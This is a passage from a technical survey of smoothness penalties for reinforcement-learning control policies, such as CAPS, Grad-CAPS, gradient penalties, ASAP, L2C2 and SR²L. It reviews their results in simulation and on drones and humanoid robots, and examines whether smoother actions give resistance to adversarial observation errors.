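L_T measures temporal smoothness as the Euclidean distance between the actions at two successive states. L_S measures spatial smoothness as the Euclidean distance between the action at s_t and the action at a randomly shifted copy of s_t. The designer sets the standard deviation σ of the shift to match the expected sensor noise. The weights λ_T and λ_S determine how much return the agent should give up for smoother actions.

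For each recorded transition, training runs the policy on the state, its successor and the shifted copy, then adjusts the network's weights to increase J_CAPS. Both penalties depend only on the policy network's outputs, so the algorithm can compute directly how each weight affects them. If a designer instead subtracted a smoothness penalty from the reward, the policy would learn about smoothness only through an estimate of how much reward each action brings. Mysore and colleagues argue that this estimate is too unreliable to convey such fine detail.

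For the cart policy u = −kx from section 1, L_T is k times the distance the cart moves in one step, and L_S averages about 0.8kσ. Both shrink with k, so the penalties push k toward zero, while J pushes it toward the value that earns the most reward. If the cart stands still, L_T is zero for any k, but L_S still grows with k.

Mysore and colleagues say the penalties reduce the policy's Lipschitz constant around the states that matter. But L_S averages over random shifts of training states, so it can miss rare regions, or particular directions of shift, where the action changes sharply.

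### A score for smoothness

To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues record the sequence of actions and split it into oscillations of different frequencies with a Fourier transform. The smoothness score is

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × Σ M_i f_i,

where M_i is the amplitude of the oscillation with frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of actions per second. A lower score means smoother control. An oscillation at 20 Hz adds ten times as much to the score as one of the same amplitude at 2 Hz. Earlier work looked for the highest peak in the spectrum, but the signals from neural networks often spread over many frequencies without a clear peak.

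The score also grows with the amplitude, so scores from different tasks are not comparable. A policy that never changes its action scores a perfect zero, so the score means little without the return.

### CAPS in simulation

The benchmark experiments covered four simulated tasks and four reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG). Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents for each combination, with and without CAPS. The table shows the averages for TD3, with smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000.

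| Task | Reward without CAPS | Reward with CAPS | Score without CAPS | Score with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −152.7 | −172.8 | 43.9 | 5.92 |
| LunarLander | 271.1 | 270.3 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | −6.52 | −6.34 | 5.70 | 4.63 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 3088 | 3872 | 9.09 | 7.89 |

CAPS made actions smoother on average in all 16 combinations of task and algorithm, while average reward rose in seven and fell in nine. On the pendulum, TD3 agents lost 13% of their reward because they reached the upright position more slowly. On Ant, reward rose with every algorithm, but agents trained in the same way differed in reward by hundreds of points or more, so these gains are uncertain.

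The size of the improvement also depends on the algorithm. Without any penalty, SAC and PPO, which sample actions from a learned distribution during training, were often much smoother than TD3 and DDPG. On the pendulum, CAPS lowered SAC's score from 9.32 to 4.93.

### CAPS on a real drone

Mysore and colleagues tested the penalty in hardware on a quadrotor that had to follow a pilot's commands for rotation speed about three axes. They compared their agents with Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller whose designers had tuned a complicated reward to get smooth control. Only a handful of Neuroflight agents were fit to fly, and even these could overheat the motors. Mysore and colleagues reduced the reward to the tracking error and a minimum thrust, and trained ten agents for each version of the penalty. The table gives the results of real flights, including those of a PID controller, a standard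 controller without a neural network.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight, best agent | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| PPO, temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO with CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, which the paper reports as an almost 80% reduction in power consumption. The tracking error also rose by 79%, from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues consider acceptable for flight. The PID controller used only 8.07 amps and was nearly twice as accurate as CAPS, so most of the saving was available without a new training method. The comparison with Neuroflight also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the CAPS agents had a simpler reward.

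The stronger result is reliability. All ten CAPS agents could fly, and training took a tenth of the data Neuroflight needed. The average tracking error was almost the same in simulation (9.26) as in flight (9.28).

With only the temporal term, the drone kept more of its accuracy, but its motor signals were noticeably noisy. With only the spatial term, it used little current but followed commands poorly, and its motor signals settled into separate bands. Using both terms gave the smoothest control.

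Averaging the actions with a filter before they reach the motors is simpler, but it can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained policy for the one-dimensional tracking task. Two caused overshoot and small oscillations, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The policy had learned to control a system without a filter, and adding one delays and alters the system's response. If the filter is included during training, the next position depends on earlier actions that the policy can't observe. Supplying those actions as extra inputs worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

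CAPS still needs carefully chosen weights. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) tested it while comparing ways to improve a robot-manipulation policy. With both weights at 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the robot succeeded in 96.0% of attempts. With a spatial weight of 5, a temporal weight of 1 and σ = 0.02, its motion was smoother but its success rate fell to 73.3%. The paper measured smoothness only on successful attempts.

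### Grad-CAPS and steady change

A flaw in the temporal term of CAPS, L_T, is that it can give a sudden change the same penalty as a gradual one, because it measures the total distance that the action travels. If an action rises from 0 to 1, L_T adds up to 1 whether the action jumps in one step or climbs by 0.1 in each of ten steps. An action that alternates between 0 and 0.1 for ten steps also receives a total penalty of 1, although it ends where it started.

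Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, replace the change in the action with the change in that change:

L_T = ‖(u_t − u_{t−1}) − (u_{t+1} − u_t)‖.

This term is zero whenever the action changes at a constant rate. The table compares the total penalty under each method for actions that are constant before and after the manoeuvre.

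| Action sequence | CAPS | Grad-CAPS, basic form |
|---|---|---|
| One jump from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten equal steps from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ten alternating steps between 0 and 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

Squaring the distances in CAPS, a common variation, makes the penalty for a single jump ten times as large as the penalty for a climb to the same value in ten equal steps. But the climb still gets the same penalty as an alternation with the same number and size of steps. Only a penalty on the second difference, the change between consecutive steps, separates a steering wheel that turns steadily from one that shakes.

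Training can still reduce the new term by making all the actions change less, which makes the policy sluggish again. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the term by the total displacement |u_{t+1} − u_{t−1}| to penalize a zigzag equally at any scale. Successive changes of +15 and −10 then give a penalty of 25/5 = 5, and changes of +3 and −2 give 5/1 = 5. Two changes in the same direction, +15 and +10, give only 5/25 = 0.2.

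The final formula mostly lacks that property. To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, it multiplies the second difference by tanh(1/|u_{t+1} − u_{t−1}|) instead. If actions lie between −1 and 1, as they do for many simulated robots, the displacement is at most 2 and this factor stays between 0.46 and 1. Consecutive changes of +0.3 and −0.2 then give a penalty of about 0.5, but changes of +0.03 and −0.02 give only 0.05. In this range the benefit must come mainly from the second difference.

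Lee and colleagues dropped the spatial term and tested Grad-CAPS only in simulation. On a task where the agent had to follow a cosine wave, the reward was −16.6 with plain SAC, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with Grad-CAPS. CAPS changed the action least but flattened the wave. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward was 13,060 with SAC, 10,126 with CAPS and 13,092 with Grad-CAPS. The average change in the action fell by 39% with CAPS but by only 10% with Grad-CAPS, so Grad-CAPS kept the reward partly by smoothing much less. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS did better than SAC on both measures, with a 34% smaller change in the action and a reward of 8,014 compared with 7,530.

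These penalties don't always make actions smoother. For TD3 on a task where a cart must swing up a pole, the average change in the action rose from 0.0097 to 0.0161 with CAPS and to 0.0214 with Grad-CAPS.

*Athena-WBC* (2026) compared CAPS and Grad-CAPS on policies that control a humanoid's whole body. A measure of jitter between 8 and 25 Hz was 0.063 without smoothing, 0.011 with CAPS and 0.007 with Grad-CAPS. A baseline policy with smoothness penalties in the reward reached 0.009. Removing those penalties had improved tracking but brought back the jitter, and the CAPS and Grad-CAPS losses let the designers suppress it separately. Grad-CAPS reduced jitter the most, but CAPS had the smallest position errors.

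### A gradient penalty for walking humanoids

CAPS estimates how steep a policy is by comparing its actions at pairs of states. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's gradient instead. The policy defines a probability distribution π(u | s) over actions, and the paper begins with the strict condition that the size of the gradient of log π(u | s) with respect to the observation must not exceed some limit for any state or action.

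Three simplifications turn this condition into a penalty. Finding the maximum over all states is intractable, so Chen and colleagues replace it with an average over the states and actions that the policy meets in training. They then turn the constraint into a weighted cost and fix the weight λ by hand. The limit is now a constant that has no effect on training, so they drop it. The result is

maximize J − λ × average of ‖∇_s log π(u | s)‖².

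A penalty on the average squared slope can leave rare steep regions in the policy. A mean action with slope 0.1 almost everywhere and slope 50 in one state out of 10,000 has an average squared slope of 0.26. A policy with slope 0.6 everywhere has 0.36, so the first policy receives the lower penalty even though its Lipschitz constant is at least 50. The name "Lipschitz-constrained policies" reflects the method's origin, and training does not certify a Lipschitz bound for the network.

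The gradient of the log-probability also differs from the slope of the action. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a standard deviation τ that is the same in every state, the squared gradient, averaged over the actions, equals the sum of the squares of all the partial derivatives of μ, divided by τ². With one observation, one action and a slope of 2, the penalty is 16 for τ = 0.5 and 4 for τ = 1. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making exploration more random, without making the mean action any less steep. *PPF* (2025) avoids this by penalizing the gradient of μ(s) directly, since that is the part of the policy that runs on the robot. The log-probability version is still used, for instance in *DAMP* (2026), a method for training humanoids to walk.

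Chen and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to follow walking commands, with three training runs per method. Action jitter measures how quickly the acceleration of the action changes.

| Method | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 26.56 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 24.98 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
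| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

With λ = 0.002, the penalty removed 92% of the jitter and 10% of the return. Multiplying λ by five removed another 38% of the return, because the robot became sluggish and its joints moved at about a quarter of their previous speed. The penalty also has to cover the policy's whole input, which includes a history of past observations as well as the current one. When Chen and colleagues penalized only the gradient with respect to the current observation, jitter was 7.16 instead of 3.21.

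The policies then walked without further training on four real robots, which were two Fourier GR1 models, a Unitree H1 and the smaller Berkeley Humanoid. On the robots they measured, Chen and colleagues found action jitter between 1.11 and 1.66 on smooth, soft and rough surfaces, in ten-second tests of policies from three training runs. The robots also recovered from pushes, though the paper's only evidence for this is video. The real-robot measurements include no other smoothing method, so they show that the penalty is enough for basic walking but not that it is better than the alternatives.

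A later comparison was less favourable to the gradient penalty. In simulation, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, found that smoothness rewards gave a lower-body action rate of 5.92 and a task return of 36.02, while the gradient penalty gave a higher action rate (8.75) and a lower return (30.73). These researchers were promoting a rival method, and the ranking may depend on the weight of the penalty, to which the return is very sensitive. But their result weakens the claim that the gradient penalty can simply replace smoothness rewards.

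Panchal and colleagues instead set limits in physical units, such as an action rate of 5 radians per second for the upper body and 20 for the lower body. During training, episodes become more likely to end early as the robot approaches a limit. On a real Unitree G1, the upper-body action rate was 0.10, compared with 0.25 with smoothness rewards, while the lower-body rate was nearly the same (1.03 against 1.04). A limit in radians per second is easier to choose than a weight without units, but the robot can still exceed it, as it did in about 0.1% of simulated time steps. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) also object that a softly enforced penalty loses its physical meaning, and they set different limits for different directions.

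### ASAP and states that the system can reach

The spatial term of CAPS compares the policy's action at a real state with its action at a state made by adding random noise. If the noise shifts each of a robot's joint readings independently, the new state may describe a pose with one foot inside the floor. Smoothing the policy at states that never occur uses up some of its flexibility.

ASAP, the method in Kwak and Hwang's *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. If the random disturbance in the physics is limited in size and the next state depends on it smoothly, all the states that could follow a given state lie within a bounded distance of one another. For example, if a disturbance of at most 0.05 moves the next state by at most twice its own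 size, no two of these states are more than 0.2 apart.

ASAP adds a second output to the policy network, the predictor, which observes only s_{t−1} and estimates the action that the policy will take at s_t. Training then uses three penalties:

1. The spatial penalty moves the action π(s_t) towards the prediction, which it treats as fixed.
2. The prediction penalty moves the prediction towards the action, which it treats as fixed.
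3. The temporal penalty is a version of the Grad-CAPS second difference.

Separate weights let the predictor learn at a different speed from the policy. A perfect predictor outputs the average action over all the states that could have followed s_{t−1}, so the spatial penalty equals the variance of the action over those states. A steep policy turns a small spread in the next state into a large spread of actions, so its penalty is larger.

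The spatial penalty only works if the next state can vary for a given previous state. If s_{t−1} fully determined s_t, a perfect predictor would reduce the penalty to zero for any policy, however steep. The physics in the Gymnasium benchmarks that Kwak and Hwang used has no random disturbance, so the next state varies mainly because the agent takes random actions to explore. The theorem behind the method takes the policy's Lipschitz constant as given, so minimizing the penalty doesn't prove that the constant is small.

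The tests with PPO covered six simulated tasks. ASAP gave the best or joint-best smoothness score on five and the highest return on three, and it lowered the score by 43.3% on average compared with plain PPO. The results for two simulated legged robots were:

| Method | Hopper return | Hopper score | Walker return | Walker score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2902 | 1.709 | 2654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2362 | 0.281 | 2179 | 0.565 |
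| Grad-CAPS | 2737 | 0.193 | 1967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2691 | 0.179 | 3128 | 0.345 |

The differences in return are no larger than the spread within each method, about 900 to 1,200 points. Grad-CAPS already achieves most of the improvement in smoothness. In a separate experiment, Kwak and Hwang removed the spatial part of ASAP and kept only the second difference. The scores rose to 0.241 on Hopper and 0.541 on Walker, which are worse than the Grad-CAPS scores in the main comparison, so the contribution of the new spatial term is hard to determine. In a cleaner test, they trained finished SAC policies further with the predictor alone. Smoothness improved by 15.1% on average, and the return hardly changed.

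ASAP also worked in more realistic simulations with randomized physics and noisy observations. A robot arm that had to reach a target came within 0.62 cm on average instead of 0.90 cm, because it trembled less near the goal. When the arm had to lift a cube, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) fell from 2.315 to 0.926 at almost the same average return. However, the spread of returns doubled, and Kwak and Hwang think that in some training runs the penalty suppressed exploration so much that the agent didn't learn the task properly. They report no tests on real robots.

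In October 2026 the same group published a method that needs no spatial term. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the temporal penalty already limits the expected difference between the actions at states that lead to the same next state. The reason is the triangle inequality. If s and s′ both lead to s⁺, then

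‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ ≤ ‖π(s) − π(s⁺)‖ + ‖π(s′) − π(s⁺)‖,

and the temporal penalty makes both terms on the right small. The proof covers only states with a shared successor, but in the experiments the effect extended to spatial smoothness more generally. Whether that also protects a policy against false observations is a separate question.

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, gradually raises the weight of the penalty from the start of training, so the agent first learns to do the task and then learns to do it smoothly. They report much less oscillation without a loss of performance, in simulation and in the real world. This gradual increase could plausibly prevent failures like the one in the cube task, where the penalty may have restricted exploration before the agent had learned to lift.

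## Whether smoother actions mean resistance to false observations

A smoothness penalty may not make a policy resistant to false observations, because it changes how the policy acts on training observations, and the false ones may never have appeared in training.

Kwak and Hwang write the two kinds of smoothness as inequalities. Temporal smoothness requires

‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ ≤ K

for every two successive states, so K is a change in action per time step. Spatial smoothness requires

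‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖ ≤ K × ‖s − s̃‖

for every state s̃ similar to s, so K is a change in action per unit of observation. Certified robustness requires a proven limit on the change in action for every false observation within ε of the true state. A policy can have one of these properties without the others, as three small examples show.

### A cliff beside the path

Suppose a policy receives 100 measurements, and one of them, from a tilt sensor, is 0 in every state visited during training. The policy returns action 0 when the tilt is below 0.05 and action 1 when it is above. The action is 0 in all of the visited states, so the temporal penalty is zero and the smoothness score is perfect. But a false tilt reading of 0.06 changes the action from 0 to 1.

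The spatial term of CAPS, which compares the action at a state with the action at a randomly shifted copy, can miss such cliffs. Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 in each of the 100 measurements. Its total length is then about σ√100 = 0.1, but it typically moves any single measurement by only about 0.01. The cliff is 5σ away in the tilt reading, so a random shift crosses it with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and a million comparisons would produce 0.3 crossings on average. An attacker with the same total length of 0.1 can shift the tilt reading alone by 10σ, twice as far as necessary.

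Testing with random noise would miss the cliff for the same reason. Noise of this size would cause a crossing in about one of every 3,500 episodes of 1,000 steps.

Tests with random noise also underestimate the danger for a policy whose action never changes abruptly. If the action is a linear function of n measurements with Lipschitz constant L, noise with standard deviation σ in each measurement changes the action by about Lσ, while an attack of the same length can change it by Lσ√n. The factor √n is 3.3 for Hopper and 168 for an Atari policy. In the Pong experiment of section 2, the plain network also withstood random noise far larger than the deliberate errors that defeated it.

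Raising σ to 0.05 would make one shift in six cross the cliff. But the shifts in all the other measurements would also be five times as large, so the penalty would push the policy to act alike in states where the task may call for different actions. *L2C2* (2022), which proposes a penalty of the same name, points out that CAPS can impose global smoothness if σ is badly chosen, because a normal distribution covers the entire space.

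The L2C2 penalty instead scales the shifts to the distance that the system moves in one step:

s̃ = s_t + (s_{t+1} − s_t) × u,

where u is random. The original version draws a separate u between −1 and 1 for each measurement. A simplified version, which several later robotics projects adopted, draws a single u, so all the shifted states lie on the line through s_t and s_{t+1}. Neither version ever shifts a measurement that stays the same from one step to the next. In the example, the tilt is always 0, so L2C2 would never sample a state beyond the cliff, however long the training lasts.

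Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, mention the argument that the temporal term of CAPS is redundant because successive states are also nearby states. That is roughly true along the system's direction of motion, but a sensor error can point in any direction. Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal penalty also limits action differences between states with a shared successor, but this doesn't cover states that the system never visits, because training has no transitions from them.

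### A gentle policy that never settles

The opposite combination occurs in the tracking task of section 3. If the policy answers a tracking error s_t with the action ks_t, the next error is (1 − k)s_t, as for the cart in section 1. For k = 2 the error only changes sign, so starting from 0.3 it alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, and the action alternates between 0.6 and −0.6. The policy's Lipschitz constant is only 2. With σ = 0.01 the spatial penalty averages 0.016, while the temporal penalty is 1.2 at every step.

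*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues) identifies observation noise and a non-smooth policy as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating actions. In this example, the measurements are exact and the policy is a straight line, but the actions still oscillate because the policy's correction is too large for the system it controls.

The same policy is also defenceless against false observations. With an observation error v_t the next error is −s_t − 2v_t, so an attacker who always gives v_t the same sign as s_t increases the size of the tracking error by 2ε per step. For ε = 0.01, no action is wrong by more than 0.02, but after 100 steps the tracking error has grown by 2. At k = 1.9 the worst tracking error that the attacker can sustain is 19ε, or 0.19, and at k = 1 it is ε, or 0.01. The attacker's effect on the tracking error is therefore bounded at k = 1.9 but not at k = 2, although the two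 Lipschitz constants are almost the same.

### A limit on the change per step

Engineers can enforce temporal smoothness exactly by setting a fixed limit on how much the action can change per step. Suppose a cart moves by the action at each step, and the correct action is 0, but a false observation makes the policy output 1. The table shows how far the cart drifts before the action returns to 0, with and without limiting the change in action to 0.1 per step.

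| Length of the attack | Drift without limit | Drift with limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
| 20 steps | 20 | 20 |

The limit reduces the harm of a brief glitch tenfold. In a longer attack, the action climbs to 1 over ten steps, so the cart drifts less at the start. But after the attack ends, the action takes another ten steps to return to 0, and the extra drift during those steps cancels the initial reduction. The limit also delays the response to a real push.

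A temporal penalty is weaker than such a limit because it acts only during training. It makes the action change little between successive states the agent met, but a false observation need not resemble any of them. The first false reading can therefore move the action across its whole range in one step, as at the cliff. A smoothness measure also would not reliably expose an attack. For example, the Grad-CAPS penalty of Lee and colleagues is zero when an attacker pushes the action in one direction at a constant rate.

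### Penalizing the worst observation nearby

The cliff escapes CAPS because random shifts rarely point towards it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, replace the random shift with the most harmful one. Their method, SR²L (Smooth Regularized Reinforcement Learning), uses the penalty

average over visited states s of max ‖π(s) − π(s + δ)‖²,

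where the maximum covers every δ of size at most ε. For the policy with the cliff, this maximum is 1 at every visited state as soon as ε exceeds 0.05. The average penalty under random shifts was about 0.0000003.

The maximum has no simple formula, so for each state SR²L searches for it:

1. Start from a random δ within the allowed size. The start must not be δ = 0, because the difference between the actions is zero there, its smallest possible value, and the gradient is zero too.
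2. Compute the gradient of the difference with respect to δ, which gives the direction of fastest increase.
3. Move δ in that direction with a step size of 0.2ε, and bring it back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the permitted region.
4. After ten such moves, adjust the policy's weights to reduce the difference at the δ found, treating δ as fixed.

For agents that sample their actions from a normal distribution, SR²L instead divides the squared difference between the mean actions by the variance of the distribution. Training also adjusts this variance, so the agent can lower the penalty by exploring more randomly, as it can with the gradient penalty of section 3.

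Shen and colleagues also tried a version that smooths the value network, which estimates the return Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. As in section 2, smoothing the value network does not limit how steep the policy is. For example, if Q(s, a) = s × a and actions lie between −1 and 1, a change in s changes the value of any action by at most the same amount. But the best action is +1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative, so it jumps at zero.

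Shen and colleagues tested SR²L with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO, on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task. SR²L raised the average reward on all four. They argue that smooth policies suit natural systems, which change smoothly from state to state, and that the penalty helps training by leaving fewer policies to search.

### Why the search gives no certificate

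The search in SR²L finds a harmful observation error, but it may not be the worst one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the inner problem is not concave, so it can have many separate peaks, and they rely on experience that gradient steps solve it well in practice. The search gives a lower limit on the true maximum, whereas a certificate needs an upper limit.

The search can also miss a cliff. Suppose a policy with 100 inputs returns 0 until the average error across its inputs exceeds 0.5ε, and 1 after that. If the search draws each input's starting error at random between −ε and ε, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.06ε, so the cliff is almost nine standard deviations above the expected average of zero. The search therefore almost certainly starts where the policy is flat and the gradient is zero, and none of its ten moves changes δ. The penalty is then zero, but an attacker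 who adds ε to every input changes the action from 0 to 1. Trained networks are seldom perfectly flat, but a slight slope may lead the search either to the cliff or elsewhere.

Even a perfect search would not be enough. The penalty is an average, so it can stay low while the policy is very steep in a few states. It also covers only states from training, and a false observation that causes a wrong action may move the system to a state the agent never visited. And because training weighs the penalty against the return, it stops reducing the penalty when further smoothing would lower the return too much. These limits apply equally to CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and the gradient penalty of section 3.

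One way to obtain an upper limit is to track the range of possible values through the network. If two inputs each have an error between −ε and ε, their difference has an error between −2ε and 2ε. Repeating this calculation for every layer gives a range that is guaranteed to contain the action, although it can be far too wide. RADIAL-PPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, trains with a penalty based on such ranges. Each range is valid only for one state and one set of weights, so an engineer has to repeat the calculation on the finished policy for every state that matters.

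### What smoothness scores leave out

Most comparisons of smoothing methods measure how much the actions oscillate, not how steep the policy is. Christmann and colleagues say they are concerned with oscillation when the policy runs rather than the smoothness of the function itself. Their benchmark covers a standard PPO agent and seven smoothing methods on eight tasks, with nine training runs each. The methods include CAPS, L2C2 and LipsNet, a network that rescales its output to keep its local steepness within a learned limit.

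A combination of LipsNet and L2C2 performed best. Its control was 26.8% smoother than plain PPO's, and it lost at most 2.8% of the return. These figures leave out two tasks, Ant and LunarLander, because the results varied so much between methods. On LunarLander the combination lowered the smoothness score by 85%, but the return fell from 170 to −281, so the agent no longer landed properly. Christmann and colleagues suspect that training got stuck on smoothness before the agent had learned the task. The result was even more extreme when spectral normalization was applied to the last layer alone on a task where a robot hand has to turn a cube. The smoothness score fell from 1.82 to 0.09 and the return from 5025 to 166.

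Christmann and colleagues also ran the policies on a real four-legged robot. They had trained these policies with simulated sensor noise, varying friction and other random changes, which alone made the actions smoother. With this training, many differences between the methods shrank, and on two of the three tasks several methods were less smooth than plain PPO. When someone lifted the robot or turned it over, the plain policies produced sudden bursts of oscillation, while the policy with LipsNet and L2C2 stopped moving until the robot was upright on the ground again. This suggests some resistance to unusual observations, but these observations were true, and the benchmark contains no deliberate attack.

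A more recent paper, *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026), also scores policies only on return and oscillation. The method's only smoothness penalty is the squared difference between successive actions. At each training update, it removes the part of the smoothing step that would work against the return and scales the rest relative to the step that improves the return. It reduced oscillation on all six tasks with both algorithms tested. On Hopper with TD3, the oscillation score fell from 3.061 to 0.240 and the return from 3604 to 3078. With the conflicting part left in, the oscillation score fell to 0.053, but the return collapsed to 317. Such an agent may be hard to attack, like the constant policy of section 1, but its return is too low for it to be useful.

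### Tests with random noise

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, did add errors to the observations, though only random ones. They set out to explain why the original L2C2 smooths so little and found three flaws:

1. The penalty should count nearby samples more heavily, and it measures distance by the largest of the random numbers that shift the measurements. With 100 measurements, that largest number is about 0.99 on average, so almost every sample counts as distant and receives nearly the smallest weight.
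2. The penalty compares two distributions of actions with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. Between two normal distributions whose means are eight standard deviations apart, the squared distance is already 0.9997, so making them more alike barely lowers the penalty. The pressure to smooth therefore disappears just where the policy is steepest.
3. The penalty is an average, so mild cases hide the severe ones.

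The redesign corrects the weights, replaces the Hellinger distance with a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps growing as the distributions move apart, and prioritizes samples with a penalty above the average. If 99 samples in a batch of 100 have a penalty of 0.1 and one has 10, an ordinary average gives each sample 1% of the influence on how training adjusts the penalty, while the redesign gives almost all of it to the severe one. But the redesign can only prioritize a severe case if the random shifts have found it, and, as in the original, these shifts leave any measurement that doesn't change between steps at its true value.

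The simulated tests used three tasks, two algorithms and 20 training runs per condition. The six main conditions were no smoothing, the gradient penalty of section 3, the simplified L2C2, the original L2C2, the redesign and a variant of the redesign. After training, Kobayashi and Yamanaka ran 100 episodes, adding normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.01) to the observations. The redesign reduced changes in the action the most and improved the return in every case except Hopper with one of the algorithms.

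On a task where a cart balances two linked poles, one algorithm produced jittery actions under the noise despite the gradient penalty. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to the gradient describing the policy only in an extremely small neighbourhood of each state, while the noise moves the observation a finite distance. A policy can have zero gradient at a state and still change its action abruptly 0.005 away.

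They then trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation and tested it in the real world with six velocity commands, repeated ten times. The redesign followed the commands about as accurately as the policy without smoothing and used less energy. When they removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the robot without smoothing fell over and the one with the redesign kept walking, though the evidence for this is a video. A sudden change of command is a true input that the policy should react to, so this robustness differs from resistance to false observations. Kobayashi and Yamanaka did not deliberately attack the policies in any test.

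### Tests with deliberate attacks

Shen and colleagues tested SR²L on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots, under random and deliberate errors. As ε grew, the smoothed policies lost reward much more slowly than the unsmoothed ones. However, the researchers found the deliberate errors with the same ten-step search that had produced the training penalty, so the test could not reveal weaknesses that this search misses.

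Li and colleagues used stronger attacks. Their comparison includes SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. Like SR²L, it penalizes the largest change in the policy's distribution of actions that an error of size ε can cause. The table shows the average return over 50 episodes for the median agent of 17. The "Action attack" column gives the return under an attack designed to change the action as much as possible at each step. The last column gives the lowest return across six tests, which include random noise and two attacks that train a second agent as the attacker.

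| Task | Method | No error | Random noise | Action attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3081 | 2923 | 1763 | 79 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3518 | 2835 | 3045 | 1286 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4662 | 4628 | 4507 | 336 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4875 | 4907 | 4833 | 997 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5048 | 4463 | 918 | −213 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 4780 | 4983 | 3759 | 1443 |
| Ant | PPO | 5381 | 5329 | 1768 | −3107 |
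| Ant | SA-PPO | 5367 | 5217 | 5114 | 2355 |

Random noise hardly affects even the unprotected policies, which keep between 88% and 99% of their return. Testing only with random noise can also favor the policy that is more fragile under attack. On Hopper and Ant, plain PPO does slightly better than SA-PPO under random noise, but its lowest return under attack is far worse.

The penalty on the worst nearby observation helps. SA-PPO's lowest return under attack is higher on all four tasks, and on three of them it loses little or no return when observations are accurate. Still, under the strongest attack it keeps only 20% to 44% of its normal return. On Ant, it loses 5% of its return to the attack on the action, which is close to what it trained against, and 56% to a learned attack.

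Basing the penalty on a proven range did not solve the problem either. RADIAL-PPO's lowest return was about the same as SA-PPO's on Ant (2364) and lower on the other three tasks. Li and colleagues' own method, BAR-PPO, trains the agent to earn a high return while it acts on the false observations that change its actions the most. Its lowest returns were 1340 on Hopper, 2699 on Walker2d, 3181 on HalfCheetah and 2825 on Ant, all higher than SA-PPO's. A penalty on action changes penalizes a harmless change as much as a ruinous one of equal size, whereas an agent trained on its return under false observations learns which changes lower that return.

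Li and colleagues did not test CAPS, Grad-CAPS, L2C2 or ASAP. These penalties limit the policy's response to the worst nearby observation less directly than SA-PPO does, so there is little reason to expect them to withstand learned attacks better. L2C2 and its redesign did well under random noise, but so does plain PPO, so those results do not show whether they would withstand learned attacks.

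## What a Lipschitz bound guarantees about the chosen action

If a policy network has a proven Lipschitz bound L, an engineer can calculate, before the policy runs, a limit on how much a false observation can change the network's output. Smoothness penalties provide no such limit. How useful the limit is depends partly on whether the policy outputs a quantity, such as a torque, or picks an action from a list.

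### Actions on a continuous scale

Suppose the true state is s and the policy observes s + v, where v has size at most ε. The definition of L gives

‖π(s + v) − π(s)‖ ≤ L‖v‖ ≤ Lε.

The limit holds at every state, including states that never occurred in training. But, as in section 1, it rules nothing out once Lε reaches the largest change the motor can make. For actions between −1 and 1, that happens when ε reaches 2/L. It happens sooner for actions in the middle of the range. An action of 0 can change by at most 1 in either direction, so the limit rules nothing out there once ε reaches 1/L.

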